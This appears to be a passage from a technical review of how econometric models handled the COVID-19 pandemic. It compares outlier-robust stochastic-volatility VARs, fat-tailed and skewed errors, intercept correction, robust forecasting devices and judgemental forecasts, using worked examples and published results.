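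$$v_t = A^{-1}\Lambda_t^{1/2} O_t Q_t\, \varepsilon_t, \qquad q_{j,t}^2 \sim \text{inverse gamma}\left(\frac{d_j}{2}, \frac{d_j}{2}\right)$$

This is the form for a full VAR. The diagonal matrices $\Lambda_t^{1/2}$, $O_t$ and $Q_t$ hold each variable's $\sigma$, $o$ and $q$, and $A$ allows shocks to different variables to move together. Fixing every $q$ at 1 gives SVO, and also fixing every $o$ at 1 gives ordinary SV.

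The multiplier $q$ turns normal shocks into shocks with a Student $t$ distribution, whose tails are fatter the lower its degrees of freedom $d$. For a series with $t$ errors and no other volatility changes, an observation with error $e$ gets the weight

$$w = \frac{d+1}{d + e^2/\sigma^2}$$

In the slope example, the normal shock size is 0.87. If $d = 3$, the extreme pair gets a weight of about 1/200 and the slope is 0.48. If $d = 20$, the weight is about 1/32 and the slope is only 0.36. At full weight the pair would count as much as 400 ordinary ones, so even at 1/32 it still has a large influence. Moderately fat tails are not enough to protect the coefficients from a pandemic-sized shock.

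The estimated $d$ was 3, the lowest value allowed, for about half of the 16 series, and above 20 for six others. When the model included fat tails, the estimated probabilities of large outliers fell sharply.

### Treating outliers as missing

SV, SVO and SVO-t discount an extreme month in the estimation but leave the starting point of the forecast alone. The fourth version removes the extreme value from both. Carriero and colleagues treat any observation more than five interquartile ranges from its series median as missing, and otherwise use ordinary SV. (The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the data.) In a one-lag model the forecast is then

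$$\phi^h\, E(y_t \mid \text{data without outliers})$$

Suppose $\phi$ is 0.5 and a fall of 4 comes just before the fall of 20. For normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, the cutoff is about 6.7, so the model keeps the fall of 4 but replaces the −20 with −2. Its next forecast is then −1 instead of −10. The new forecast is closer if growth rebounds to 15, but 9 points too high if the slump fades at the usual rate.

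The five-range rule's results depend heavily on how much a series normally varies. The rule flagged payroll growth only during the pandemic, but it flagged real income repeatedly over the postwar period, and industrial production in December 1959, when output rebounded after a steel strike. It never flagged the unemployment rate, even at 14.7%, because the rate varies so much over an ordinary business cycle that its interquartile range is wide. If a series has an interquartile range of 2 points, an observation has to be 10 points from the median before the rule flags it.

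### Payroll volatility in 2020

The table shows the estimated volatility of US payroll growth at an annual rate. Each model carries the lasting part of this volatility forward into its forecasts.

| Model | Peak volatility | Peak of the lasting part |
|---|---|---|
| SV | about 60 | about 60 |
| SVO-t | about 90 | about 12 |
| Outliers as missing | about 8 | about 8 |

SVO-t put April's volatility higher than SV did because it could fit the spike without assuming that it would last. Its forecast bands were therefore much narrower than SV's. The lasting part of its volatility estimate was still about eight times its level at the start of the year, and its bands remained wider than before the pandemic for almost a year. The two models' central forecasts were similar for most variables, including payrolls in May 2020.

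The missing-data version usually had the narrowest bands, except in its unemployment forecasts of September and December 2020, where its bands were wider than those of SVO-t. This is probably because the rule never flagged unemployment, so the model was still ordinary SV for that series.

### Which model fitted best

Because there were too few pandemic months to compare average errors, Carriero and colleagues added up the log scores of one-month-ahead forecasts for all 16 variables. The table gives each model's total minus the total for ordinary SV, so a positive number means a better fit than SV.

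| Period | SVO-t | SVO | Outliers as missing | Constant volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–1984 | 8 | 33 | 17 | −250 |
| 1985–2007 | −42 | −10 | −7 | −385 |
| 2008–2014 | 22 | 30 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 – February 2021 | 225 | 233 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 – February 2021 | 3 | −1 | −66 | −618 |
| 1975 – February 2021 | 244 | 335 | −783 | −9,200 |

The missing-data version scored 740 points below SV in the pandemic year. (The paper's text gives the gap as about 950, which is closer to the gap between the missing-data version and SVO.) Discarding the outliers keeps the forecast bands narrow and makes no allowance for another outlier, so a month like April 2020 sharply lowers the log score. With normal errors, a miss of $k$ standard deviations lowers the score by about $k^2/2$ points, so a single miss of 38 standard deviations lowers it by about 720.

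Most of the lead that SVO and SVO-t have over SV comes from four months, March to June 2020. Without those months, the lead over the whole period shrinks from 335 to 101 points for SVO and from 244 to 22 for SVO-t. The evidence that outlier models fit better in general is therefore much weaker than it looks from the totals, at least for SVO-t.

Ordinary SV fitted best from 1985 to 2007, during the long calm of the Great Moderation. A model that assigns probability to outliers has less left for ordinary months. With $p$ at 1%, SVO loses about 0.01 points per variable in a month without a large shock, or about 40 points over 16 variables and 276 months. A single shock of seven standard deviations would offset about 17 of those points. SVO's actual loss was only 10 points, so some such shocks probably occurred even then. SVO-t lost more because it treats moderately large shocks as common.

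### Forecast accuracy before the pandemic

Carriero and colleagues tested whether SVO-t forecasts worse than SV outside the pandemic, using forecasts made from 1975 to 2017. They used the data available in April 2021 rather than the figures available at the time of each forecast. The two models' point forecasts were about equally accurate, with RMSEs mostly within 1% or 2% of each other.

The density forecasts improved at longer horizons. Twelve months ahead, the CRPS was 2% to 6% better for nine of the 16 variables, including income, consumption, payrolls and share prices. At 24 months, the gains for those nine were 6% to 15%, and real income, the series with the most outliers, improved the most. For unemployment, consumer prices and Treasury yields, the change at these two horizons ranged from a 3% gain to a 1% loss.

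The pattern suggests that the gain comes from better forecasts of volatility rather than better coefficients, as Carriero and colleagues also conclude. SV can only fit a spike as a jump in the random walk, which raises $\omega$ and makes the forecast bands widen too fast. The effect of $\omega$ in the formula above grows with the horizon, and so do the gains.

Carriero and colleagues recommend SVO-t because it had slightly better density forecasts at long horizons, although SVO had better log scores. They also tried a version with one outlier multiplier for all variables, loosely similar to Lenza and Primiceri's scaling. It detected almost no outliers before March 2020, because those outliers mostly affected single series, and it had no advantage over separate multipliers.

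### Fat tails in factor models

A dynamic factor model can treat an extreme value as an error in one series. Carriero and colleagues cite a nowcasting model by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella that does this with an extra term:

$$x_{i,t} = \lambda_i f_t + e_{i,t} + z_{i,t}, \qquad z_{i,t} \sim t$$

In the factor model, the outlier $z_{i,t}$ has a Student $t$ distribution and affects only one published figure. If a strike cuts car production for a month and other series are normal, the model can assign the fall to $z_{i,t}$ and leave its estimate of the business cycle unchanged. Treating an observation as missing is the extreme case, in which $z_{i,t}$ has infinite variance. In a VAR, a shock feeds into later months through the lags even if it has a low weight in the estimation.

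Discounting outliers this way works best when they are confined to a few series. In April 2020 most series collapsed together, which looks like a movement in the common factor.

### Skewed errors

Recessions are usually sharper than recoveries, so large shocks may tend to go in one direction. Mnasri, Dionne and colleagues (2025), in *COVID-19, US macroeconomic tail risk, and inflation forecasts*, allow for this in a VAR with 12 quarterly US series from 1980 to 2023. For one variable, their shock is

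$$u_t = (\xi_t - E\xi_t)\,\gamma + \sqrt{\xi_t}\,\sigma_t \varepsilon_t$$

where $\xi_t$ plays the role of $q_t^2$ in SVO-t, and $\sigma_t$ follows ordinary SV. If $\gamma$ is negative, quarters with a large $\xi_t$ tend to have large negative shocks.

The model's forecasts of the consumer price level had an MSFE 53% below that of a Bayesian VAR with normal errors at four quarters, 85% below at eight and 96% below at twelve. Mnasri and colleagues attribute this to the combination of fat tails, skewness and changing volatility. Skewness probably contributed little, because the estimates of $\gamma$ were clearly different from zero for several variables when volatility was constant, but centred on zero once the model included SV.

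Fat tails probably did little for most of the pandemic either. In samples ending in 2019, 2020 and 2021, the estimated degrees of freedom for the four main variables were above 90, so the distributions were practically normal. The estimates fell only in the sample ending in mid-2022. The comparison also began well before the pandemic, and the density forecasts made at the end of 2019 already beat the rival's by about the usual margin. SV is therefore the most likely source of the gain, since the rival had constant volatility.

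The rival was also so weak that beating it shows little about how useful the new model is. Its CRPS for the logarithm of the price level eight quarters ahead averaged 0.535 over five forecast origins from 2019 to 2021. A point forecast with that score would be wrong about the price level by a factor of 1.7. The new model scored 0.14, but a forecast of no change in prices would have scored 0.13 even over 2021 and 2022, when prices rose by about 14%.

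Mnasri and colleagues also summarise a study by Hartwig, who found that data on six core US series supported a model with both fat tails and changing volatility. In his model, the pandemic was a rare event rather than a lasting rise in volatility. Mnasri and colleagues' own estimates fit that description only for unemployment. In those estimates, the volatility of GDP and the federal funds rate stayed above its pre-pandemic level into 2022. The volatility of consumer prices fell in 2020, returned to its pre-pandemic level during 2021 and rose above it only in the first half of 2022.

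### Absolute loss in estimation

Another approach leaves volatility out and changes the loss function used to estimate the coefficients. The pinball loss for a forecast $q$ is

$$L_\tau(y, q) = \tau \max(y - q, 0) + (1-\tau)\max(q - y, 0)$$

Minimizing this loss gives the $\tau$ quantile of the outcome. With $\tau = 0.95$, the loss from a forecast that is too low is 19 times the loss from one that is too high by the same amount, so the best forecast is the value that the outcome exceeds 5% of the time. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is half the absolute error and the best forecast is the median.

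Absolute loss gives extreme outcomes less influence than squared loss does. Suppose the least squares slope is 0.5 across 100 ordinary pairs of consecutive months, and we add a pair in which a value of 1 is followed by a fall of 20. The least squares slope drops to 0.30, while absolute loss gives a slope of 0.49 if the ordinary data are normally distributed.

Absolute loss is much less effective when the predictor is extreme, because a pair's influence on the slope is proportional to the size of the predictor, however large the error. With the original pair, a fall of 20 followed by a rise of 15, the slope under absolute loss is about 0.28, which is better than the −0.5 from least squares but worse than the results from SV or dummies. The predictors were extreme in the months after April 2020, so absolute loss alone would have given forecasters only partial protection.

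Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, used pinball loss to forecast the whole distribution of the monthly change in US unemployment from 130 predictors. They estimated linear models and neural networks by minimizing

$$\sum_t L_\tau\big(y_{t+1}, f(x_t;\theta)\big) + \lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the model's forecast from the predictors $x_t$, $\theta$ stands for its weights, and the last term shrinks them towards zero. They chose $\lambda$ and the type of network on forecasts for 1980 to 1999, then tested the models on the years from 2000 to 2024.

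They found that shrinkage was essential and that allowing for nonlinear relations improved accuracy only slightly. The risk of a bad outcome varied a lot over time, while the chance of an unusually good one varied little. A model of the median alone would not show this difference. These findings are stronger evidence for shrinkage and for forecasting several quantiles than for pinball loss as a way to handle outliers.

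### Comparisons of forecasts made after 2020

Most models differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell which feature helps. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) compares 19 VARs, several of which differ in only one feature. The models forecast ten quarterly US series, including GDP, the federal funds rate and the GDP deflator, from the end of 2020 to 2025. All of them were therefore estimated on data that included the spring of 2020, but none was tested on forecasting it.

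The table gives log scores for forecasts one quarter ahead from two families of models. Each shock has its own volatility in the first family, while all variables share a common volatility in the second. Higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Family | Volatility | Normal errors | Student $t$ errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate volatilities | Constant | −15.08 | −14.11 |
| Separate volatilities | SV | −13.21 | −13.41 |
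| Shared volatility | Constant | −17.13 | −15.37 |
| Shared volatility | SV | −15.07 | −15.32 |

Stochastic volatility (SV) improved the score by about 2 points when errors were normal. Fat-tailed $t$ errors helped a lot when volatility was constant, but lowered the score slightly when the model already had SV. They lowered it in all six pairs of SV models in the study at this horizon, and in four of the six at four quarters. Shang and colleagues' conclusion that $t$ errors improve forecasts holds only for the average over all models, which includes the large gains under constant volatility.

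SV and fat tails are partly substitutes, since both reduce the weight of spring 2020. Once SV has done this, fat tails mainly add probability for new extremes, and the years after 2020 had few. This caused the same small loss that SVO had from 1985 to 2007, so the result might be different in a sample with another crisis. In the models with shared volatility, fat tails did lower the average scaled absolute error of point forecasts by 5% to 9% one quarter ahead.

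The study also tests Lenza and Primiceri's scaling, which scored −16.19 at one quarter, against −15.94 for a similar model with constant volatility, and did worse at four quarters too. Schorfheide and Song found that the scaling's bands stayed too wide in 2021, which would explain the worse scores, though Shang and colleagues don't examine the cause. The study has only 19 outcomes at one quarter and 16 at four, and it reports no significance tests, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little.

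Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, tested whether adding common factors to a VAR with SV helps. Their VAR has 20 quarterly US series and three factors, which roughly represent real activity, prices and financial conditions. They tried one version in which the factors persist from quarter to quarter and another in which a factor affects only the quarter in which it occurs. The table shows how each version changed the squared errors of one-quarter-ahead forecasts compared with an SV model without factors. Negative numbers are improvements.

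| Variable | 2008–09, persistent | 2008–09, one-quarter | 2020–21, persistent | 2020–21, one-quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funds rate | −57% | −49% | −46% | −58% |
| Consumer prices | −6% | −6% | −31% | −16% |
| GDP | +16% | +122% | +12% | −6% |
| Unemployment | +7% | +94% | +15% | +14% |

Factors helped with interest rates and prices in both crises, but not with unemployment. For GDP, the one-quarter version did much worse than the other in the financial crisis but better in the pandemic. This fits the long slump in output after 2008 and its collapse and rebound in 2020.

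For prices, the one-quarter version forecast better at the start of the pandemic, but the persistent version became more accurate during 2021 as inflation continued. To get the better forecast throughout, a forecaster would have had to switch versions at the right time. Each crisis contributes only eight quarters, so these results don't establish a general rule.

Hiraki and colleagues also let volatility shift the central forecast, on the theory that uncertainty itself affects the economy. In 2020 and 2021, this changed the squared errors for the four variables in the table by less than two percentage points.

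### When a lasting change looks like an outlier

All these methods assume that a large error carries little information about the coefficients. This assumption is wrong after a structural break, when the large errors are the evidence that the economy has changed.

With $t$ errors, a larger change can have less influence on the estimate than a smaller one. An observation's influence is its weight times its error. With $d = 3$, this influence is greatest for an error of about 1.7 standard deviations and is two thirds lower at 10 standard deviations.

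Suppose a series varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 for 100 months, then moves permanently to an average of 10. A year later, the ordinary sample mean is 1.1. An estimate of the mean with $t$ errors and $d = 3$ is about 0.06 if the modeller keeps $\sigma$ at 1. The five-range rule discards all twelve new months, and would continue to discard most of the new data for about two years, until the new values made up nearly a fifth of the sample and widened the interquartile range.

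Models with lags adapt faster because each forecast starts from the latest value, even if the coefficients are out of date. The missing-data version doesn't have this advantage, since it discards the latest value too.

SVO has some protection against treating a long run of large errors as outliers. It assumes that outliers are independent, so with $p$ at 1%, the probability of three in a row is one in a million. If large errors continue, the model will soon attribute them to the lasting part of volatility. But this still gives the new data less weight, and it widens the forecast bands without correcting the central forecast. A forecaster can at least treat several flagged months in a row as a reason to check for a break.

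The estimates from 2020 and 2021 do not show whether this mistake occurred. Carriero and colleagues re-estimated their models as new data arrived and found that most coefficients barely changed in the versions with SV. Like Lenza and Primiceri's similar result, this is only weak evidence that the economy had not changed, because the models would have discounted signs of a change. Carriero and colleagues note that their treatment of outliers could be combined with coefficients that change over time. Such a model would still have to distinguish large errors caused by shocks from those caused by changes in the coefficients, using the same few observations.

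Discounting does not always keep the estimates stable, either. In the model of Mnasri and colleagues, which has both SV and fat tails, prices hardly responded to unemployment shocks in data up to 2019. With data up to mid-2020, a rise in unemployment lowered prices strongly. With data up to mid-2021 the response had reversed, and with data up to mid-2022 it was again close to zero. At least some of this movement is probably distortion that the model failed to remove, because a real relation is unlikely to have changed that often in two years. Mnasri and colleagues instead read it as a Phillips curve that steepened and then flattened, but Cerrato and Gitti date the steepening to March 2021, shortly before this model's response reversed.

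## Correcting forecasts with recent errors, judgement and faster data

After a lasting change in the economy, a method that discounts large errors will keep making them. Forecasters can instead use the errors to shift the next forecast, or add information that the model lacks, such as whether a government is paying firms to keep their workers. Both methods worked in some months of the pandemic and failed in others.

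### Adding the latest error

Intercept correction adds a model's latest error to its next forecast. Suppose a model always forecasts 2% inflation, and inflation rises to 5%. The model's error is 3 percentage points, so the corrected forecast for the next quarter is 5%. The table shows the forecast errors if the rise lasts and if it ends after one quarter.

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Sum of squares |
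|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rise, model | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| Lasting rise, corrected | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| One-quarter rise, model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| One-quarter rise, corrected | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Real errors also contain noise, which the correction carries into the next forecast. If the average of the series has shifted by $\delta$ and ordinary shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared errors are

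$$\text{uncorrected: } \delta^2 + \sigma^2, \qquad \text{corrected: } 2\sigma^2$$

The full correction therefore improves the forecast on average only if the shift is larger than a typical shock. A more cautious forecaster adds only a fraction $k$ of the error. The best $k$ is $\delta^2/(\delta^2+\sigma^2)$, which is 50% when the shift equals a typical shock and 90% when it is three times as large. But forecasters don't know $\delta$ at the time, and they can't tell from a single error how much of it will last.

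Intercept correction would have made forecasts of US GDP growth much worse in the third quarter of 2020. By Ho's figures, GDP fell at an annual rate of 33% in the second quarter and rose at a rate of 38% in the third. A model that forecast 2% growth in both quarters would have missed by 35 and 36 percentage points. Adding the second quarter's error to the third-quarter forecast would have lowered it to −33%, a miss of 71 points.

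For inflation, the same correction would have improved the forecast for 2022 but worsened the one for 2023. In November 2021, the SPF panel's median forecast for 2022 was 2.7%, which proved 4.4 points too low. A year earlier the panel had forecast 2.0% for 2021, but it now expected 5.8%, an error of 3.8 points. Adding this error to the 2022 forecast would have raised it to 6.5%, only 0.6 points below the outcome. Repeating the correction in November 2022 would have added more than 4 points to the forecast for 2023, when inflation fell back to about 3%.

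### Forecasting from recent changes

Many models have a long-run mean to which their forecasts return. If the mean has moved, the forecasts keep heading for the wrong level, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *The value of robust statistical forecasts in the Covid-19 pandemic*, explain. Their remedy is a "robust device", which forecasts from the latest value and recent changes instead. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2022), in *Covid-19 forecasting and implications for macroeconomic forecasting*, build one by differencing a model after estimating it. For a one-lag autoregression, this gives

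$$\hat y_{T+1} = y_T + \phi\,(y_T - y_{T-1})$$

The constant, and with it the long-run mean, has disappeared. The forecast is identical to the one from intercept correction, because adding the latest error to the model's forecast gives

$$(c + \phi y_T) + (y_T - c - \phi y_{T-1}) = y_T + \phi\,(y_T - y_{T-1})$$

Suppose unemployment used to average 5%, $\phi$ is 0.9, and the rate has been 8% for two months. The original model forecasts 5.8% a year ahead, while the robust device forecasts 8%. The device's forecast is right if the mean has risen to 8%, but 2.2 points too high if the old mean still holds.

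The formula also extrapolates the latest change. In April 2020 US unemployment rose by 10.3 points to 14.7%, so with $\phi$ at 0.9 the robust forecast for May would have been 24%. Castle and colleagues mention that replacing the latest value with a local average makes the forecasts smoother.

They also use a more cautious method, Cardt, which they developed from their entry in the M4 forecasting competition. It averages three simple forecasts. The first extends the recent growth rate after removing unusually large changes. The second is an autoregression that switches to differences if its coefficient is close to 1. The third halves the recent trend and adds a correction based on past errors. Cardt then adds the averaged forecasts to the end of the data, fits a richer autoregression to the extended series, and uses the fitted values as the final forecasts.

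### Unemployment in Britain

British unemployment in 2020 was a good test because the usual relation between output and unemployment no longer held. Output in April was 28% lower than a year earlier, but unemployment hardly changed because the government's furlough scheme paid 80% of the wages of workers whose employers did not have enough work for them.

Castle and colleagues compared Cardt with an econometric model of monthly unemployment. The model's main predictors are the previous month's unemployment, wages, and a stand-in for profits (economic growth minus the real interest rate). It was estimated on data from 2002 to 2019, passed every diagnostic test and needed no special treatment of the financial crisis. Its forecasts even used the actual value of the profits measure for the month being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have had.

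The table gives the absolute errors in percentage points.

| Month forecast, 2020 | Model, 1 month ahead | Cardt, 1 month ahead | Model, 3 months ahead | Cardt, 3 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 0.82 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.06 |
| May | 0.66 | 0.01 | 1.63 | 0.14 |
| June | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| July | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| August | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| September | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

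Cardt was far more accurate than the model during the lockdown. The model was better from June for forecasts one month ahead and from August for forecasts three months ahead, when unemployment began to rise but Cardt's forecasts did not. The model was also slightly better in the calm year of 2019, with an average error three months ahead of 0.08 points, compared with 0.11 for Cardt.

A regression to find the best weights on the two forecasts gave all the weight to Cardt in 2020, but it used only seven to nine forecasts per horizon, so the lockdown months largely determine the result. Cardt got a perfect score for April because it forecast almost no change and the furlough scheme made that forecast right, so the score is not evidence of foresight.

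Less information sometimes gave better forecasts. When Castle and colleagues replaced the actual profits measure with a Cardt forecast of it, the model's one-month error for April fell from 0.82 to 0.25 points. The Cardt forecast had missed the collapse in profits, so the model did not predict the job losses that the furlough scheme prevented. By June the Cardt forecast was missing the rebound in profits, and the model did worse than with the actual figures.

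The direct remedy was to include the policy in the model. Castle and colleagues added a dummy variable for March to May and estimated its effect as the data arrived. With data to March, the estimated effect was a 0.17-point reduction in unemployment, which was too uncertain to help much. With April's data, the estimated reduction was 0.50 points and the average error of forecasts made that month fell from 0.67 to 0.18 points, but half of the lockdown was over by then.

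Castle and colleagues also use the model's forecasts to estimate what unemployment in Britain would have been without the furlough scheme. For April to June 2020, the model predicted 1.546 million unemployed, 169,000 more than the version with the policy dummy and 225,000 more than Cardt. These differences are doubtful estimates of the policy's effect because they include any error from applying the model to a fall in output far outside its sample.

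Institutional forecasters were much too pessimistic that year. In August 2020 the Bank of England forecast 7.5% unemployment for the fourth quarter, while Cardt's forecast was 4.7%. The rate peaked at 5.3%. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research, in *Prospects for the UK economy* (2020), expected about 10% later in the year, but said the rise would be smaller if the furlough scheme continued past October. The government extended the scheme, so the institute's error came largely from its assumption about policy.

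Castle and colleagues later extended the test to the end of 2021. The table gives the RMSEs over those two years, in percentage points.

| Months ahead | Model | Robust version of the model | Cardt | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Differencing the model slightly improved its forecasts one and two months ahead but worsened those three months ahead. The model went wrong again in April 2021 because its profits measure uses twelve-month growth, which jumped when the collapse of April 2020 became the base of comparison.

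Castle and colleagues also tried switching from the model to Cardt whenever forecasts of COVID cases changed sharply. This did about as well as using Cardt all the time, and they found little evidence that the case forecasts helped. The simple average did equally well without them.

Such rankings could easily reverse in another country or period. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) calls the literature inconclusive on which model forecasts unemployment best, and describes unemployment as persistent within regimes, with abrupt shifts between them.

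In the United States, the crudest robust forecast, which assumes no change from the latest month, did well over a longer period. *4Cast Lab* (2026) compares it with two automatic methods, exponential smoothing and an ARIMA model (an autoregression extended with differencing and past errors), for forecasts made from April 2010 to August 2025. One month ahead, the no-change forecast had an RMSE of 0.82 points, compared with 0.86 for smoothing and 0.97 for ARIMA. Twelve months ahead, its RMSE was 2.00, compared with 2.59 for smoothing and 2.81 for ARIMA.

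But the jump in April 2020 alone accounts for about 86% of the no-change forecast's total squared error at one month. A single ARIMA forecast that missed by 7 points would explain the ARIMA model's entire disadvantage at this horizon, and a forecast that extrapolated April's rise into May might have missed by that much.

### How much history to use

A forecaster who suspects a break can also re-estimate the model using only recent data. As with a rolling window, this reduces bias but increases variance. Suppose a series has 100 months of data before a shift in its mean and 12 months after it. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimated mean, with the variance of monthly noise set to 1.

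| Size of the shift | Last 12 months | All 112 months | Average of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.806 | 0.227 |

The short window is best after a large shift, but worse than the full sample after a small one. Averaging is best after the small shift and is never the worst choice here. Rossi describes a general version by Pesaran and Timmermann, who average forecasts from many window lengths, weighting them either equally or by past accuracy. The average has performed well in practice.

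Short windows make the outlier problem worse. In the earlier slope example, a fall of 20 followed by a rise of 15 moved the slope from 0.5 to −0.5 in a sample with 100 ordinary pairs. With only 24 ordinary pairs, the slope would move to −0.68, then jump back to 0.5 when the extreme pair left the window.

*SynForecast* (2026) simulates 300 monthly series twice, once with a single large shift in level and once without, to isolate the shift's effect on forecasts. Exponential smoothing, which used the whole history, was slightly less accurate after any shift at least six months old. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older shifts but did much worse after shifts within those months. All the simulated shifts are lasting, so the results do not show how much reacting to a temporary shift would hurt accuracy.

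Time-varying coefficients avoid a fixed window. The coefficients follow a random walk, and the model updates them a little with each new observation. If only the mean varies, the update is

$$\hat\mu_t = \hat\mu_{t-1} + K\,(y_t - \hat\mu_{t-1})$$

which is an intercept correction that adds a fraction $K$ of each error and keeps it. The fraction depends on how variable the mean is. If the monthly steps in the mean have 1% of the variance of the noise, $K$ settles at about 0.1, and the estimate takes about seven months to cover half of a lasting shift. If the two variances are equal, $K$ is about 0.62 and the estimate covers more than half in one month. But a one-off fall of 20 then lowers the estimated mean by 12 points instead of 2.

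Such updating can't work quickly in a full VAR because there is too little data. Ho points out that a VAR with six variables and 12 lags has 432 coefficients, and that forecasters in spring 2020 needed results before they had enough data to tell which coefficients had changed. Rossi adds that coefficients can seem to drift just because a small model omits relevant variables.

Dating a break is difficult even years later. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) studies Canadian inflation with an algorithm that divides a series at the dates where its behaviour changes most. The algorithm places breaks in February 2021 and January 2024, but a standard test for a break in a one-lag autoregression finds none (p = 0.28). If the algorithm's dates are right, the high-inflation period lasted 35 months, so a forecaster who waited for three years of data after the first break would have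 finished collecting them just after the second, when they were no longer relevant.

### Borrowing errors from the financial crisis

In April 2020 there were no pandemic errors to learn from, so Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanovic (2020), in *Forecasting the Covid-19 Recession and Recovery*, used errors from the 2008–09 financial crisis. They forecast quarterly US GDP growth from monthly indicators such as industrial production and employment. They then corrected each forecast by adding the error that the same model had made at the corresponding stage of the financial crisis. If the model had been 6 points too optimistic then, they lowered the new forecast by 6 points.

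Their reasons were that both crises brought large shocks and high uncertainty. VoxEU's *Forecasting Covid-19 recession and recovery* adds that interest rates were again near zero, which left central banks less room to help. Foroni and colleagues also tried a "similarity" approach, estimating the models only on data from the financial crisis and the recovery from it. This changed the forecasts much less than adding the old errors did.

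The correction brought estimates for the first quarter of 2020 closer to the actual figure and made forecasts based on different indicators agree more. It also implied a much slower recovery. Ho compares the forecasts with the outcomes. GDP was forecast to fall at annual rates of about 10% in the second quarter and 5% in the third, but it fell at a rate of 33% and then rose at a rate of 38%. The correction had moved the third-quarter forecast in the wrong direction.

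The corrected forecasts all relied on the same analogy, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy. Ho argues that forecasters could have seen the analogy's weakness at the time, because many people already expected this recession to be deeper and shorter than the last. Forecasters could have used the corrected forecasts as a bound on how slow the recovery might be.

Other analogies did no better overall. Ho reports that Ludvigson, Ma and Ng's forecasts based on past natural disasters were fairly good for industrial production but poor for new unemployment claims and service jobs.

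### A separate shock for the pandemic

Primiceri and Tambalotti's forecasts of April 2020, which turned out too pessimistic, came from a model that treats the pandemic as a new kind of shock. With one variable, a simplified version of the model is

$$y_t = x_t + p_t, \qquad x_t = \phi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad p_t = g\,p_{t-1} + h\,v_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the ordinary business cycle and $p_t$ is the effect of the pandemic. The pandemic shock $v_t$ is zero before March 2020, $h$ is its immediate effect, and $g$ determines how long the effect lasts. The forecaster chooses a future path for $v_t$, such as one in which the pandemic fades by the end of the year.

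Primiceri and Tambalotti attributed every surprise in the March and April data to the pandemic. They assumed that it would spread through the economy like ordinary business cycle shocks, which means that $g = \phi$. To show why this matters so much, the table gives the damage remaining six months after a shock that initially lowers output by 10.

| | Pandemic shock ends after one month | Pandemic shock halves every month |
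|---|---|---|
| $g = 0.9$ | 5.3 | 11.8 |
| $g = 0.3$ | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With $g$ at 0.9, output is still far below normal even if the pandemic ends immediately. The forecasts could therefore be too optimistic about the pandemic and too pessimistic about the economy. Ho suggests giving $g$ a range of values, mostly below $\phi$, instead of fixing it. The central forecast would then show a faster recovery, and the bands would reflect disagreement about how long the slump would last.

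The euro area model in *The euro area's pandemic recession* includes a short-lived shock of this kind, called "forced savings", which represents households' inability to spend because of the restrictions. Since the shock does not persist, the model implies a quick recovery in consumption. But its estimates use data to the end of 2021, when the rebound was already known.

### Removing the pandemic with health data

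Ng also put pandemic indicators into a factor model for more than a hundred US series. As Ho describes it, the model is

$$X_t = H F_t + \alpha z_t + u_t$$

where $F_t$ contains the usual common factors and $z_t$ is a moving average of the growth in COVID cases or hospitalizations, set to zero before the pandemic. Subtracting $\alpha z_t$ leaves data from which the pandemic has, ideally, disappeared.

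Extending the data from February 2020 to the end of the year hardly changed the most important factor. The others had correlations of at least 0.65 with their earlier versions, and about half were nearly identical. Ng then forecast each series from the factors and the health data. The remaining errors were typically about as large as in the recessions of 1973–74, 1981–82 and 2007–09. In a model by Carriero and colleagues that did not use health data, estimated uncertainty had reached about three times its peak in the Great Recession.

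The adjustment looks more successful than it was, because Ng first removed much of the initial collapse by giving the series separate means before and after March 2020 and using a dummy to absorb March itself. The method would also have been of little use in April 2020, because $z_t$ had been zero for the whole earlier sample, leaving almost no data from which to estimate $\alpha$. The effect of a given rise in cases probably changed later, as people adapted and vaccines arrived.

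### Judgement

Most private forecasters make hybrid forecasts, which combine a model with judgement. Cook, Lusompa and Matschke of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City tested such forecasts on the growth of US imports and exports from 2019 to the third quarter of 2023. They compared the average forecast of three private firms with forecasts from three models: one with only a time-varying mean, Carriero and colleagues' outlier model, and one with many predictors and time-varying coefficients.

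One quarter ahead, the private forecasts missed by about 10 percentage points on average and the models by about 15. Nearly all of this gap came from the five quarters between early 2020 and early 2021. Before and after that period, the models were about as accurate as the private forecasts, and sometimes more accurate. For forecasts one year ahead, judgement did not clearly improve accuracy, and two of the models were slightly more accurate for exports.

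Cook and colleagues attribute the short-term gain to judgement, since forecasters could follow hospitalization rates, vaccine news and delays at ports. But the private forecasts were for the current quarter, while the models used data only up to the end of the previous one. Part of the gain may come from having several more weeks of ordinary data, as with the SPF's early lead over the VAR. An average of three forecasts also tends to beat a single one. Isolating the effect of judgement would require comparing each firm's final forecast with its own model's forecast from the same day.

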